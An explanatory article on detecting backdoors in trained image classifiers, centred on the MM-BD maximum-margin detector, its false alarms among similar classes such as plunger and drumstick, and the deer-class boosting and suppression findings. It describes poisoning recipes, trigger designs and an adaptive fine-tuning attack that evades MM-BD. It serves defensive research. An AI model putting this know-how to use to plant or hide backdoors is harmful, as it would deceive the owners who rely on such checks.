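# Margin-based detection of backdoors in neural classifiers with semantically similar classes

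## How a detector scores the classes of a trained classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or stop sign. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts to fit labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden rule that such a network has learned alongside its proper task. The network performs normally on ordinary pictures, but returns a label that an attacker chose in advance when a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The attacker's label is the target class. The source classes are the one or more classes whose pictures the network assigns to the target class when the trigger is present.

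Triggers can be hard to notice. The triggers that Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) tested in *MM-BD* included a 3-by-3-pixel patch pasted over the picture, a same-sized patch blended in at a fifth of full strength, and a chessboard pattern that brightens every second pixel by 3 steps out of 255.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training set. They take some pictures from the source classes, add the trigger, relabel them as the target class and mix them with the genuine examples. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with the target class because the trigger is the one thing these mislabelled pictures have in common. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues planted a patch trigger with only 500 poisoned pictures, against 50,000 genuine ones. The trigger then worked on 99.9% of test pictures. Accuracy on untouched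 pictures was 91.6%, the same as for classifiers without a backdoor, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not notice the attack.

Someone who holds the training data can search it for poisoned pictures, and someone who runs the classifier can screen its inputs. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) addresses the post-training setting, in which the defender has the trained classifier but not its training data. Anyone who downloads an app containing a classifier is in this position, as is anyone who inherits an old system whose training data was lost. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) adds the example of a government agency that buys a trained model with no right to see the training set. Any remaining evidence of a backdoor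 is in the weights, which the defender has to use to work out whether there is a backdoor and, if so, which class is its target.

Wang and colleagues make detection harder still by assuming that the defender has no clean classifier for the same task. They point out that a defender who had one could use it instead. The defender can still compare the model's classes with each other. Many detectors do this by computing one number for each class and raising an alarm if one class's number lies far outside the range of the rest.

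The choice of score matters a great deal. A poor score can make the target class hard to distinguish from the innocent ones, or make an innocent class stand out. The second error is a particular concern when many of the classes are similar, and the proposed remedy is a seemingly very minor change to the score.

### Three scores for one class

Just before its final step a classifier holds one raw number for each class. This number is the logit. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit wins. Write $g_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ when the input is $x$. The margin of class $c$ at that input is its logit minus the largest logit among all the other classes:

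$$m_c(x) = g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x)$$

The margin is positive where class $c$ wins and negative where it loses.

Take an invented classifier with three classes, and suppose for simplicity that only three inputs exist.

| Input | Logit of cat | Logit of dog | Logit of truck | Margin of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 11 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| R | 4 | 9 | 0 | −5 |

The cat logit is highest at P, but whatever in P raises it also raises the dog logit almost as much, so the softmax gives cat a probability of only about 73%. At Q the cat logit is lower, but the probability of cat is above 99.9%.

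A detector could sum up the cat class in at least three ways. Score A is the maximum logit, the largest value that the logit reaches over the set $X$ of all allowed inputs:

$$A_c = \max_{x \in X} g_c(x)$$

For cat, A is 14. Score B is the margin at the logit maximum. The defender searches for the input with the largest logit, exactly as for A, and only then reads off the margin there:

$$B_c = m_c(x_c^*), \quad \text{where } x_c^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} g_c(x)$$

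The search ends at P, so B is 1. Score C is the maximum margin, for which the search climbs the margin itself:

$$C_c = \max_{x \in X} \left[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \right]$$

That search ends at Q, and C is 8.

B and C are both margins and are easy to confuse. C is never smaller than B for the same class, because C is the maximum over a set of inputs that includes the one used to compute B. The gap between them depends on whether other classes share the class's features. If none do, the input with the highest logit may also have nearly the highest margin. If another class is similar, as with cat and dog here, B and C can be far apart.

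The scores also differ in how they respond when the same constant is added to every logit at an input. Adding 5 to all three logits at Q makes them 16, 8 and 6. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so no probability or prediction changes. But score A rises from 14 to 16, and B rises from 1 to 8 because the highest cat logit is now at Q. C stays at 8. Only C is determined by the classifier's probabilities, because A and B also depend on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect any decision.

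Score A also has a more practical weakness. According to Wang and colleagues, a backdoor raises the target class's logit and lowers the logits of the other classes. A measures only the rise, so if the rise is modest, the target class may not stand out and a detector built on A can miss the attack. Yang and colleagues, who write out such a detector for a simple linear classifier, note that it can also fail when an innocent class with strong features of its own reaches a logit as large as the target's.

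B takes the other classes into account, but Wang and colleagues say it causes false alarms in clean classifiers with many similar classes, because most values of B are small there and a class without a close neighbour looks like an outlier. Their detector, MM-BD (maximum-margin backdoor detection), uses C.

Why should a backdoor leave its mark on C? Wang and colleagues start from the sameness of the trigger. Genuine birds differ in species, pose and lighting, whereas the trigger recurs in every poisoned picture, and the network overfits to it. They back this up with a short derivation for a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$. Suppose that training has given every training picture a margin of at least $\tau$ in favour of its label. Let $x$ be a clean picture from source class $s$, and let $x + v$ be the same picture with the trigger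 $v$ added and the label changed to the target class $t$. Then

$$w_t \cdot (x+v) - w_s \cdot (x+v) \geq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad w_s \cdot x - w_t \cdot x \geq \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $x$ and leaves

$$w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger alone must shift the scores toward the target class and away from the source class by $2\tau$, twice the margin required for a clean image in training. The first $\tau$ cancels the evidence for the source class, and the second puts the target class ahead by the required margin.

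This makes it plausible that the target class will have a large maximum margin, but doesn't prove that it will have the largest. The inequality compares the target only with a source class, so it bounds the full margin only when every other class is a source. It also compares only lower bounds, and the maximum margin of a non-target class could be well above its lower bound. For nonlinear networks, the evidence has to come from experiments. Wang and colleagues ran a toy experiment with two-dimensional inputs and three classes of 500 training points each, inserting 10 poisoned points in one run and 100 in another. The target class had an unusually large maximum margin in both runs, and the gap was clearer with 100 poisoned points.

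### How MM-BD reaches a verdict

For a colour photograph, the allowed inputs are all images of the right size with pixel values between 0 and 1. There are too many to check, so MM-BD estimates the maximum margin by gradient ascent. The search for each class starts from an image of random noise, with each pixel value drawn between 0 and 1. Each step calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the margin, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. The margin always subtracts the logit of the class that is currently the strongest rival. If dog becomes the strongest rival while the search is increasing the margin of cat, the next steps favour changes that keep the dog logit low, which a search on the cat logit alone would not do. The search stops when a step changes the margin by less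 than one part in 100,000.

Such a climb ends on a local peak, which may not be the highest. Wang and colleagues therefore run it from 30 random starts for each class and keep the largest margin found. They report that the number of starts isn't critical. The result is a lower bound on C, since all 30 climbs may miss the highest peak.

The defender now has one score for each of the $K$ classes. If there is a backdoor, the class with the largest score, $r_{\max}$, is the suspected target. MM-BD fits a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has a long right tail, to the other $K - 1$ scores. The fitted curve is the null distribution, the spread of scores expected for classes in this classifier that are not backdoor targets. Leaving out $r_{\max}$ keeps a real target from distorting the fit, but the method assumes that at most one class is a target.

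Let $H_0(r)$ be the probability, under the fitted curve, that a single innocent class scores $r$ or less. The test then computes

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The exponent $K-1$ is needed because $r_{\max}$ was chosen as the largest score. The score of a class that is not a backdoor target falls at or below $r_{\max}$ with probability $H_0(r_{\max})$, so $K-1$ independent scores of this kind all do so with probability $H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$. Therefore $p$ is the probability that the largest of them would exceed $r_{\max}$. If $p$ is below 0.05, MM-BD reports a backdoor and identifies the class with the largest score as its target.

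The detector raises an alarm when $p$ is below 0.05. With ten classes, a top score at the 99th percentile of the fitted curve gives $p = 1 - 0.99^9$, or about 0.09, and no alarm. A top score at the 99.9th percentile gives a $p$ of about 0.009 and an alarm. The cutoff is near the 99.4th percentile with ten classes and about the 99.97th with 200. If the fitted curve is accurate, the 0.05 threshold produces a false alarm for one clean classifier in twenty, but it is hard to fit the curve accurately with only nine scores.

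Wang and colleagues took this test from Xiang and colleagues, whose detector scores pairs of classes. For each pair, it looks for a small change to the pixels that, added to the pictures of one class, makes the classifier assign most of them to the other. The smaller the change, the more suspicious the pair. This search requires clean, labelled pictures. MM-BD needs none, because it starts its climbs from noise, computes the quantity it maximises from logits alone, and compares each class with the other classes of the same classifier. It does require access to the inside of the model, because the defender has to compute gradients through it. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes MM-BD as an analysis of margins under random input noise, but only the starting points are random noise. The detector records each margin after the climb has turned the noise into the image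 that most clearly favours the class over the other classes.

The amount of computation grows with the number of classes. At thirty optimisation runs per class, CIFAR-10 needs 300 runs and a classifier with 200 classes needs 6,000. Wang and colleagues report average running times of about 27 seconds for CIFAR-10 and a little over eight minutes for the 200-class classifier. Both times were shorter than those of the other detectors they timed, all of which use clean images. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) lists MM-BD among the detectors that work without data, and criticises many of them for relying on a separate optimisation for every class, which becomes computationally demanding as models and the number of classes grow.

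For a backdoored classifier, Wang and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the detector reports an attack and names the right target class. For clean classifiers, they report the share for which the detector raises no alarm, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues measure performance the same way.

*No Trust Issues Here* (2025), an account of the winning entries in the Rayan AI Contest, reports that MM-BD was about 60% accurate on the contest's task of telling clean networks from backdoored ones. Guessing would have scored 50% if the two kinds of network were equally common. The winning entry kept MM-BD as its base and reached a substantially higher accuracy after changing, among other things, how the search starts and the statistical rule that turns scores into a verdict.

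## The plunger and drumstick classes in a clean TinyImageNet classifier

Score B, the margin at the logit maximum, has the simpler search. *Universal Post-Training Backdoor Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper that introduced MM-BD, rejects this score because it "will easily lead to false detections" when a substantial number of classes have close neighbours. Two classes are neighbours if they share many visual features, so that inputs favouring one also raise the logit of the other. A class without a close neighbour is called an isolated class.

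The example uses a clean TinyImageNet classifier, so any backdoor alarm would be false. TinyImageNet consists of 200 classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, with every picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a common 34-layer network, for 90 passes over the training pictures. Their clean classifiers labelled 60.7% of test pictures correctly on average, well below their accuracy on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has twenty times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training pictures per class, so the task would be harder even if no two classes looked alike. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that many TinyImageNet classes are similar.

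In the paper's example, a search for the input with the highest plunger logit found one where the drumstick logit was similarly large, so the plunger class had a small margin. The earlier version of the paper includes a photograph from each class to show the resemblance. Both objects have a thin handle with a blunt end. Handle-like shapes would raise both logits, and a search that maximizes only the plunger logit does not penalize them.

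Wang and colleagues then compare two histograms of this classifier's class margins. The histogram for score B contains many small values, while in the one for score C most classes have what they call "decently large" values. Both histograms use the same network, so the difference comes from the search alone.

### Which class sets off the alarm

The plunger's score is the one that went wrong, but its small margin can never cause MM-BD to flag it, because MM-BD tests only the largest score. Instead, the plunger and every other class with a close neighbour pull the null distribution towards zero.

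A class that resembles no other class is at risk of being falsely flagged. Suppose a classifier has a jellyfish class and none of its other classes look like jellyfish. An input that maximises the jellyfish logit raises no other logit by much, so the jellyfish margin is large even without a backdoor. If every class were as distinct as jellyfish, that margin would be typical and the test would not flag it. Here the detector compares it with the smaller margins of plungers, drumsticks and many other pairs of similar classes, so it looks like a sign of a backdoor.

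This would make the alarm hard to diagnose. An investigator who looked into the flagged class would find ordinary pictures of jellyfish and a network that recognises them well. The cause is the resemblance among other classes, which the alarm does not identify.

The risk of a false alarm also depends on the mix of classes. False alarms are likely when most classes have a close neighbour and very few do not, because the detector fits one curve to two populations of classes without a backdoor. If every class had a close neighbour, or if none did, the B scores would be all small or all large, and none would stand out.

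Directly maximising the margin helps by raising the scores of the classes with similar neighbours. For the plunger, the search can favour features that distinguish it from a drumstick, such as more of the rubber cup and less of the handle. The isolated class gains less because it had little interference to remove. Its score is still high, but the other classes' scores are now closer to it.

### What Wang and colleagues measured

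This account fits the histograms, but Wang and colleagues offer part of it only as a conjecture, writing that the drumstick logit rises "possibly because" the two categories are similar. Another possible explanation is that an input that strongly activates a deep network might raise many logits at once, which would make the margin at the logit's peak small whether or not the classes look alike.

The example gives some support to resemblance as the explanation. The plunger has 199 possible rivals, and the one that came close was an object of much the same shape, which would be quite a coincidence if the logits were simply rising together. But Wang and colleagues don't say how they picked the plunger. If they looked through many classes for a pair that made intuitive sense, the match is weaker evidence. A fuller check would record the strongest rival of every class at its logit peak and compare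 those rivals with the classes the network confuses on ordinary test images.

The larger gap is that, although Wang and colleagues predict false alarms under score B, they do not report a $p$-value for the first histogram or the share of clean classifiers on which a detector using B would raise an alarm. They ran their detector on a set of clean TinyImageNet classifiers, but give the number of alarms only for score C. Scoring the same classifiers with B and applying the same test would give the number for B with little extra work. Later measurements by Yang and colleagues do not provide this number, because their logit-based detector uses score A.

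The Gamma distribution that MM-BD fits complicates even that experiment, because it needs positive scores. C is positive for any class that the classifier ever predicts, but B may not be. At the input that maximizes the plunger logit, the drumstick logit could still be higher, in which case the network labels that input a drumstick and B is negative. Anyone testing B would have to choose a different distribution or decide how to handle negative scores, and the false alarm rate would depend partly on that choice.

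So the direct evidence is a pair of histograms from one clean classifier, with one named pair of classes. The histograms are good evidence that the choice of search changes the scores. Whether the change would have prevented an alarm on this classifier depends on how far apart the scores were and how the rest were spread.

### Two linear logits

A small calculation shows why B exaggerates the difference between isolated classes and the rest. It is an illustration and not a result from the paper. Give two classes, $c$ and $d$, the linear logits

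$$g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x \quad \text{and} \quad g_d(x) = w_d \cdot x$$

Let both weight vectors have the same length $w$, and let $a$ be the angle between them. Then $\cos a$ measures how similarly the classifier represents the two classes. The vectors are identical when $\cos a = 1$ and perpendicular when $\cos a = 0$. Let the input $x$ be any vector of length 1. Yang and colleagues put the same limit on inputs in their linear example, because without some limit a linear logit has no maximum.

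Now split the weights into a shared part $m$ and a distinguishing part $\delta$:

$$m = \frac{w_c + w_d}{2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{w_c - w_d}{2}$$

Then $w_c = m + \delta$ and $w_d = m - \delta$. The two parts are at right angles, because $w_c$ and $w_d$ have equal length. For the plunger and the drumstick, $m$ would stand for the handle and $\delta$ for whatever tells the two apart. The margin of $c$ is

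$$g_c(x) - g_d(x) = 2\,\delta \cdot x$$

The shared part has dropped out. It raises both logits equally and contributes nothing to the margin.

A search on the logit ends at the input that points the same way as $w_c$, which is $x = (m + \delta)/w$. If the classes are similar, most of this input consists of the shared part. The margin there is

$$B = \frac{2\,|\delta|^2}{w} = w(1 - \cos a)$$

A search on the margin ends at the input that points along $\delta$ alone, $x = \delta/|\delta|$. The margin there is

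$$C = 2\,|\delta| = w\sqrt{2(1 - \cos a)}$$

B depends on the square of the distinguishing part $\delta$, whereas C depends on $\delta$ itself. B has the square because a small $\delta$ reduces it twice. $\delta$ makes up only a small share of the input that the logit search finds, and the margin then multiplies that share by $\delta$ again. The margin search avoids the first reduction by using the whole input for $\delta$.

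| Cosine between the two weight vectors | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01w | 0.14w |
| 0.9 | 0.10w | 0.45w |
| 0.5 | 0.50w | 1.00w |
| 0 | 1.00w | 1.41w |

An isolated class, at a cosine of 0, scores ten times as high under B as a class whose neighbour is at a cosine of 0.9. Under C, it scores about three times as high (the square root of ten).

The margin search finds an input with a larger margin but a lower logit for the class itself. At a cosine of 0.9, the logit search ends at an input where the two logits are $w$ and $0.9w$, while the margin search ends where they are about $0.22w$ and $-0.22w$. The class's own logit is more than three quarters lower, and the margin is four and a half times as large. For the isolated class, switching from the logit search to the margin search lowers the logit from $w$ to $0.71w$ and raises the margin by only 41%.

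With more than two classes, the margin is measured against whichever rival is strongest. Call the class with the nearest weight vector $n$. Whatever the input, the margin of $c$ over all its rivals can't exceed its margin over $n$ alone, so

$$C_c \leq |w_c - w_n|$$

A close neighbour therefore still limits C, because no search can raise a class's score above the distance from its weight vector to the nearest other one, however well the search avoids the shared features.

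The presence of other classes can also lower the isolated class's score. Consider an example with 200 linear classes, where 198 form 99 pairs with a cosine of 0.9 within each pair, the other two are isolated, and all other pairs of weight vectors are orthogonal. B is still $0.1w$ for the paired classes and $w$ for the isolated ones. By a standard result, when all weight vectors have equal length, a class's maximum margin is the distance from its weight vector to the nearest weighted average of the others. C is therefore about $0.44w$ for the paired classes and $1.00w$ for the isolated ones. With 199 other classes, an isolated class no longer has an input that drives every other logit far below zero, so its score falls from $1.41w$ to about $w$. The isolated classes now score 2.3 times as high as the paired ones under C, compared with ten times as high under B.

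Direct maximisation therefore narrows the gap between isolated classes and the rest but does not remove it, and the gap can still be wide for near-duplicates. In the two-class calculation, a class whose neighbour is at a cosine of 0.99 has a C score one tenth that of an isolated class. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that classes with particularly strong or unique features can reach unusually large scores in clean models and cause false positives, and they include MM-BD among the detectors at risk.

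The exact factors would not carry over to the TinyImageNet classifier, because MM-BD limits each pixel to a range instead of fixing the length of the whole input, and the logits of a ResNet-34 are not linear in the pixels. The logits are linear in the features that enter the last layer, so the calculation describes that layer reasonably well if $x$ is the vector of those features. But the earlier layers cannot produce every possible feature vector. In a standard ResNet, for instance, these features are never negative, so the search may be unable to reach the vector that points along $\delta$.

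### From scores to a verdict

Whether a wide spread of scores leads to an alarm depends on the test. The following invented scores describe a clean classifier with ten classes, nine with close neighbours and one isolated.

Suppose that the defender uses B, that a Gamma distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 fits the nine lower scores, and that the isolated class scores 20. When the mean and standard deviation of a Gamma distribution are equal, it reduces to the exponential distribution, so the chance that one innocent class scores above 20 is $e^{-20/2}$, or about 0.000045. The test's formula, with its exponent of nine, gives

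$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.000045)^9 \approx 0.0004$$

This is far below 0.05. The detector reports a backdoor and names the isolated class as its target, although the classifier is clean.

Now suppose that the defender uses C. The nine lower scores rise and fit a Gamma distribution with mean 18 and standard deviation 2, and the isolated class rises slightly to 21. The chance that one innocent class scores 21 or less is now about 0.93, and

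$$p = 1 - 0.93^9 \approx 0.5$$

There is no alarm. If nine innocent classes follow this curve, the largest of them will exceed 21 about half the time.

The isolated class has a higher score in the second case, but the alarm threshold is higher too. On the first curve, any top score above about 10.3 triggers an alarm, and 20 is nearly double that. On the second, the threshold is about 23.5, so a score of 21 does not trigger one.

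These numbers favour C more than the linear calculation did, since they shrink a tenfold gap almost to nothing. Suppose instead that direct maximisation raises the nine lower scores only to a mean of 7, again with a standard deviation of 2, and that the isolated class scores 21, which is the threefold gap of the two-class example. The $p$-value is then below 0.0001, and the clean classifier fails the test under C as well. Narrowing the ratio doesn't prevent this if the lower scores remain tightly bunched. Most classes in the second TinyImageNet histogram have fairly large margins, which suggests something closer to the more favourable case, but the histogram describes one classifier, and another set of classes could give a different result.

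The top score must be higher to trigger an alarm when there are more classes, but B would still trigger one in this example. If 199 lower scores followed the first curve, as they might in a classifier with 200 classes, a top score of 20 would give a $p$-value of about 0.009, which is low enough for an alarm.

A second isolated class could prevent the false alarm. MM-BD leaves only the largest score out of the fit, so if two of the ten classes are isolated, the score of one stays in and widens the fitted distribution. Suppose the B scores of the two isolated classes are 20 and 19, and the other eight have a mean and standard deviation of 2 as before. The nine scores in the fit then have a mean of about 3.9 and a standard deviation of about 5.7. A Gamma distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives a $p$-value of about 0.2 for the top score, which is too high to raise an alarm. TinyImageNet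 has 200 classes, and many of them may well be isolated. Their scores would form a long right tail in the histogram for B and partly mask one another in the test. A histogram with many small margins and some large ones therefore doesn't establish that a detector using B would have flagged this classifier.

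## The deer class in a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier

The plunger example is relevant to the choice between scores B and C, which are both margins. The choice between a margin and the maximum logit (score A) depends on how a backdoor affects the logits. Wang and colleagues studied this in two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one clean and one with a backdoor whose target class was deer.

For each attack of this kind, Wang and colleagues used a single pixel as the trigger. They picked its position at random and brightened it by 75 steps out of 255 in all three colour channels of every poisoned picture. They added 1,000 poisoned pictures to the training set, all from one source class and relabelled as the target. On average, the trigger worked on 91% of test pictures from the source class, and accuracy on clean pictures was about 92%, similar to that of a classifier without a backdoor.

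Wang and colleagues ran the search for score A on the deer class in the clean and backdoored classifiers and recorded all ten logits at the peak. The logits of the other classes were much lower in the backdoored classifier than in the clean one, although nothing in the search pushed them down. Wang and colleagues call the rise in the target class's logit "boosting" and the fall in the others "suppression", and they give more weight to suppression.

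### Boosting and suppression

Wang and colleagues show the logits in a chart and give no values in the text, so the numbers here are invented.

| Classifier | Deer logit | Largest other logit | Margin of deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Backdoored | 23 | 1 | 22 |

Score A, the maximum logit, rises from 20 to 23, while the margin nearly triples to 22. But the defender can only compare deer with the other nine classes of the same network. If those classes have maximum logits from 17 to 24 and margins from 6 to 11, the deer logit falls within their range, while the deer margin is twice the largest of theirs.

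The margin in the table is score B, because the search maximized only the logit. Score C is never smaller than B, so it would also reflect the suppression. The experiment therefore supports using margins instead of logits, but it gives no reason to prefer C to B. The reason to prefer C is that B is expected to raise false alarms among similar classes.

How the change divides into boosting and suppression depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 11 to every logit in the second row gives 34 and 12, which looks like pure boosting, but the probabilities stay the same. Only the total of the two effects, which the margin measures, affects the classifier's decisions.

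The usual training loss tends to produce both effects together. Wang and colleagues train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. On a picture labelled $t$, this loss pushes the logit of $t$ up in proportion to $1 - p_t$ and the logit of every other class $k$ down in proportion to $p_k$, where $p_k$ is the network's current probability for class $k$. The probabilities sum to 1, so the downward pushes add up to the upward one.

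On a poisoned picture, though, most of the competing probability belongs to the source class, at least early in training, so training should mostly lower that class's logit. The deer attack had only one source class, yet the other logits fell as well, so the cause seems to be more general than competition between source and target. But this is only one pair of networks, and two networks that start from different random weights can differ in their logits for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Wang and colleagues conclude that MM-BD will easily detect an attack that a logit-based detector might miss. That is a little strong, because MM-BD failed on 5 of their 30 classifiers with this trigger and a single source class.

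### Repetition as the cause

Wang and colleagues attribute both effects to the network overfitting to a trigger that never varies. They call this overfitting "inevitable" and argue that it makes the neurons feeding the target logit unusually active.

The toy experiment used two-dimensional inputs and was designed to illustrate this. Each class's points came from a distribution with many separate clumps, to imitate the variety of genuine features. The attack's target was class 3. Two runs, one with 10 poisoned examples and one with 100, each trained a small network with three hidden layers. Both networks classified nearly 91% of clean test points correctly. The attack succeeded on 92% of triggered test points with 10 poisoned examples and on 99% with 100.

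Because the inputs have only two coordinates, Wang and colleagues could plot each class's margin everywhere and see its highest peak, without a search that might stop at a lower one. The peak for the target, class 3, stood out more with 100 poisoned points than with 10. This comparison is more useful than either run alone, because the location of class 3's points might explain a high peak but not why the peak became more unusual with more poison. However, two coordinates leave little room for a trigger alongside other features, such as a bright pixel in a picture of a horse.

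Adding more poisoned images also adds examples to the target class. In the second run, class 3 had 600 training points and each of the others had 500. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that severe imbalance can inflate a margin without any backdoor, so they tested a CIFAR-10 training set that had exactly 4,000 images per class after poisoning. MM-BD's $p$-value was $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$, so detection did not depend on the extra examples.

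The remaining claim, about repetition, is harder to test because "overfitting" has an unusual meaning here. Normally, an overfitted network does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. A backdoored network does well on new clean pictures, and its trigger also works on new pictures. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, note this difference and describe the earlier work as characterising overfitting by unusually large maximum margins. If overfitting is defined by large margins, saying that it causes them is circular. The substantive claim is that a feature that repeats exactly gains a larger margin than one that varies.

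A direct test would keep the number of poisoned pictures fixed and vary how much the trigger changes from picture to picture. The closest experiment uses an attack in which a second network generates a different trigger for each picture, and MM-BD still detected eight of ten such attacks. Wang and colleagues say these triggers resemble each other in the network's internal representation even though their pixels differ. They may well be right, but they don't report measuring the resemblance, and without a measurement almost any successful trigger could count as repetition.

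Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can alter the weights and adds noise to the updates, so training with it should weaken whatever depends on memorising individual pictures. Wang and colleagues trained five networks this way on data with a patch trigger. Accuracy fell to 58%, but the trigger still worked 88% of the time. The margins of all classes shrank, but MM-BD still detected all five attacks. This is some indirect evidence consistent with an account based on repetition, because several hundred pictures with the same patch push the weights in the same direction even if each has only a small influence.

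Highly active neurons help explain the target class's large margin for some triggers but not for others. For a patch trigger, Wang and colleagues found some neurons with much larger activations than clean pictures produce. They found that the faint chessboard trigger raised activations only slightly, and suggest that it works through small changes in a great many neurons. Its target class can still have an outlying margin, so a few extreme activations are one of several ways to produce a large margin.

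"Inevitable" is also too strong when the attacker controls the training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks with an added penalty on the target's maximum margin. With a heavy enough penalty, MM-BD no longer detected the attack, though accuracy and the trigger's success rate fell somewhat. In a stronger version, which also rewarded large maximum margins in the other classes, the trigger worked 96% of the time, accuracy was about 89%, and MM-BD's $p$-value was 0.34. Ordinary training on poisoned data tends to produce an outlying margin, but a backdoor can work without one.

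Wang, Miller and Kesidis capped the activations of backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, choosing the caps to reduce every class's maximum margin while leaving the logits of a few clean pictures roughly unchanged. The success rate of a patch trigger fell from 99% to about 2%. An earlier version of the method, which penalised large caps and ignored margins, did equally well on the patch, so this result doesn't prove that the large margin sustains the backdoor. The two versions differed most on a chessboard trigger, where the success rate fell from 99% to 82% with the earlier method and to 26% with the penalty on margins. The 26% is an average over networks with very different results.

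Repetition is also different from a network's capacity to learn a backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a "memorization capacity" that determines how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoor attacks, and prove that in some natural settings no such attack can succeed. Their theory concerns whether a network can learn a trigger at all, which it must do before the size of its margin matters.

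### Testing the linear argument

The linear derivation gives a more exact reason to expect a large margin, because it shows that the trigger must favour the target class over the source class by at least $2\tau$, where $\tau$ is the margin required of every training picture. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, as an example with three classes shows. In the example, $\tau$ is 4 and the logits are linear, so the logits of a triggered picture are the clean picture's logits plus the trigger's.

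| Class | Clean dog picture | Trigger alone | Dog picture with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (source) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Deer (target) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Truck | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Both pictures meet the training requirement, since dog has the highest score on the clean one by 4 and deer has the highest score on the poisoned one by 4. The trigger adds 8 more to the score for deer than to the score for dog, which is exactly $2\tau$. It adds even more to the score for truck, and the classifier would label the trigger alone as a truck. Deer has the highest score on the poisoned picture only because dogs look more like deer than like trucks.

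In a CIFAR-10 attack with one source class, the inequality therefore covers only one of the target's nine rival classes. Consistent with this argument, MM-BD detected attacks with many source classes more often than attacks with one for each of the five triggers that Wang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. The fall in the deer classifier's other logits goes beyond what the inequality implies.

The derivation also assumes that the attacker adds the trigger to the picture, as with the bright pixel, whereas a patch replaces part of the picture. The algebra still gives a shift of at least $2\tau$ between the clean picture and the patched one, but the shift now includes the effect of covering that part. For example, a patch over a dog's face removes evidence for dog, and this effect comes from the particular picture rather than the trigger. So no single pattern $v$ accounts for the whole $2\tau$.

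For networks that are not linear, Wang, Miller and Kesidis state an approximate version. Write $g_t - g_s$ for the target's logit minus the source's. At a clean source picture $x$, a small added trigger $v$ has to satisfy

$$v \cdot \nabla (g_t - g_s)(x) > 2\tau$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each pixel. In words, the difference between the two logits must climb steeply in the direction of the trigger. This is a statement about the neighbourhood of genuine source pictures. MM-BD searches the whole range of allowed images, most of which look like nothing in the training set, and the slope near a dog picture may not continue that far.

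In a linear classifier, the search can amplify a trigger until its pixels reach full brightness, so the faintest triggers should be the easiest to detect. The following calculation is not in either paper. The deer trigger uses 75 of the 255 available steps, so a black image with that one pixel at maximum brightness has 3.4 times the effect and favours the target over the source by at least $6.8\tau$. The chessboard trigger uses only 3 steps, so at full strength it has 85 times the effect and favours the target by at least $170\tau$.

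In the experiments, however, MM-BD detected the chessboard trigger least often among attacks with many source classes. This was true on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and on a set of German traffic signs. Deep networks evidently do not respond to an exaggerated chessboard as a linear classifier would, so the derivation is a poor guide to which backdoors will have large margins.

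The search can exaggerate genuine features as well as triggers. With $\tau$ at 4, the inequality might guarantee a margin of at least 8 for the target but only 4 for every other class. If the search then finds an image that combines the strongest truck features and has a margin of 30, but finds nothing above 15 for the target, the truck class gets the top score even though both guarantees hold.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

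A more recent method, described in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses margins to remove backdoors. The first step is to find the suspected target class. Yang, Xu and colleagues train the network to misclassify a small batch of clean pictures until its accuracy is close to chance, then pick the class to which it still gives the highest average log probability. This training is meant to damage the normal features but leave the backdoor largely intact.

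The next stage uses clean pictures from all the other classes. The loss penalises the network whenever the suspected class's logit comes within 3 of the largest other logit, which moves ordinary pictures further from being classified as the suspected class. A second penalty keeps the correct class's logit above the next-highest one. Yang, Xu and colleagues then remove the inputs to the final layer whose weights for the suspected class changed most, and briefly retrain the network to recover its accuracy on that class.

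Repulsion and capping margins have a similar effect on the target, although the name "repulsion" suggests the opposite. Capping lowers the highest margin that the target can reach on any input. Repulsion increases the other classes' lead over the target on ordinary pictures, which makes the target's margin on them more negative.

Across nine conventional attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 96.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. In a separate test with a patch trigger, Yang, Xu and colleagues chose settings under which ordinary retraining left the attack 93% successful. Adding the penalty on the suspected class cut the success rate to 70% with a required lead of 1, 43% with a lead of 2, 36% with a lead of 5 and 5% with a lead of 10. A trigger adds a limited amount to the target's margin, so it fails when the other classes lead by more than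 that amount.

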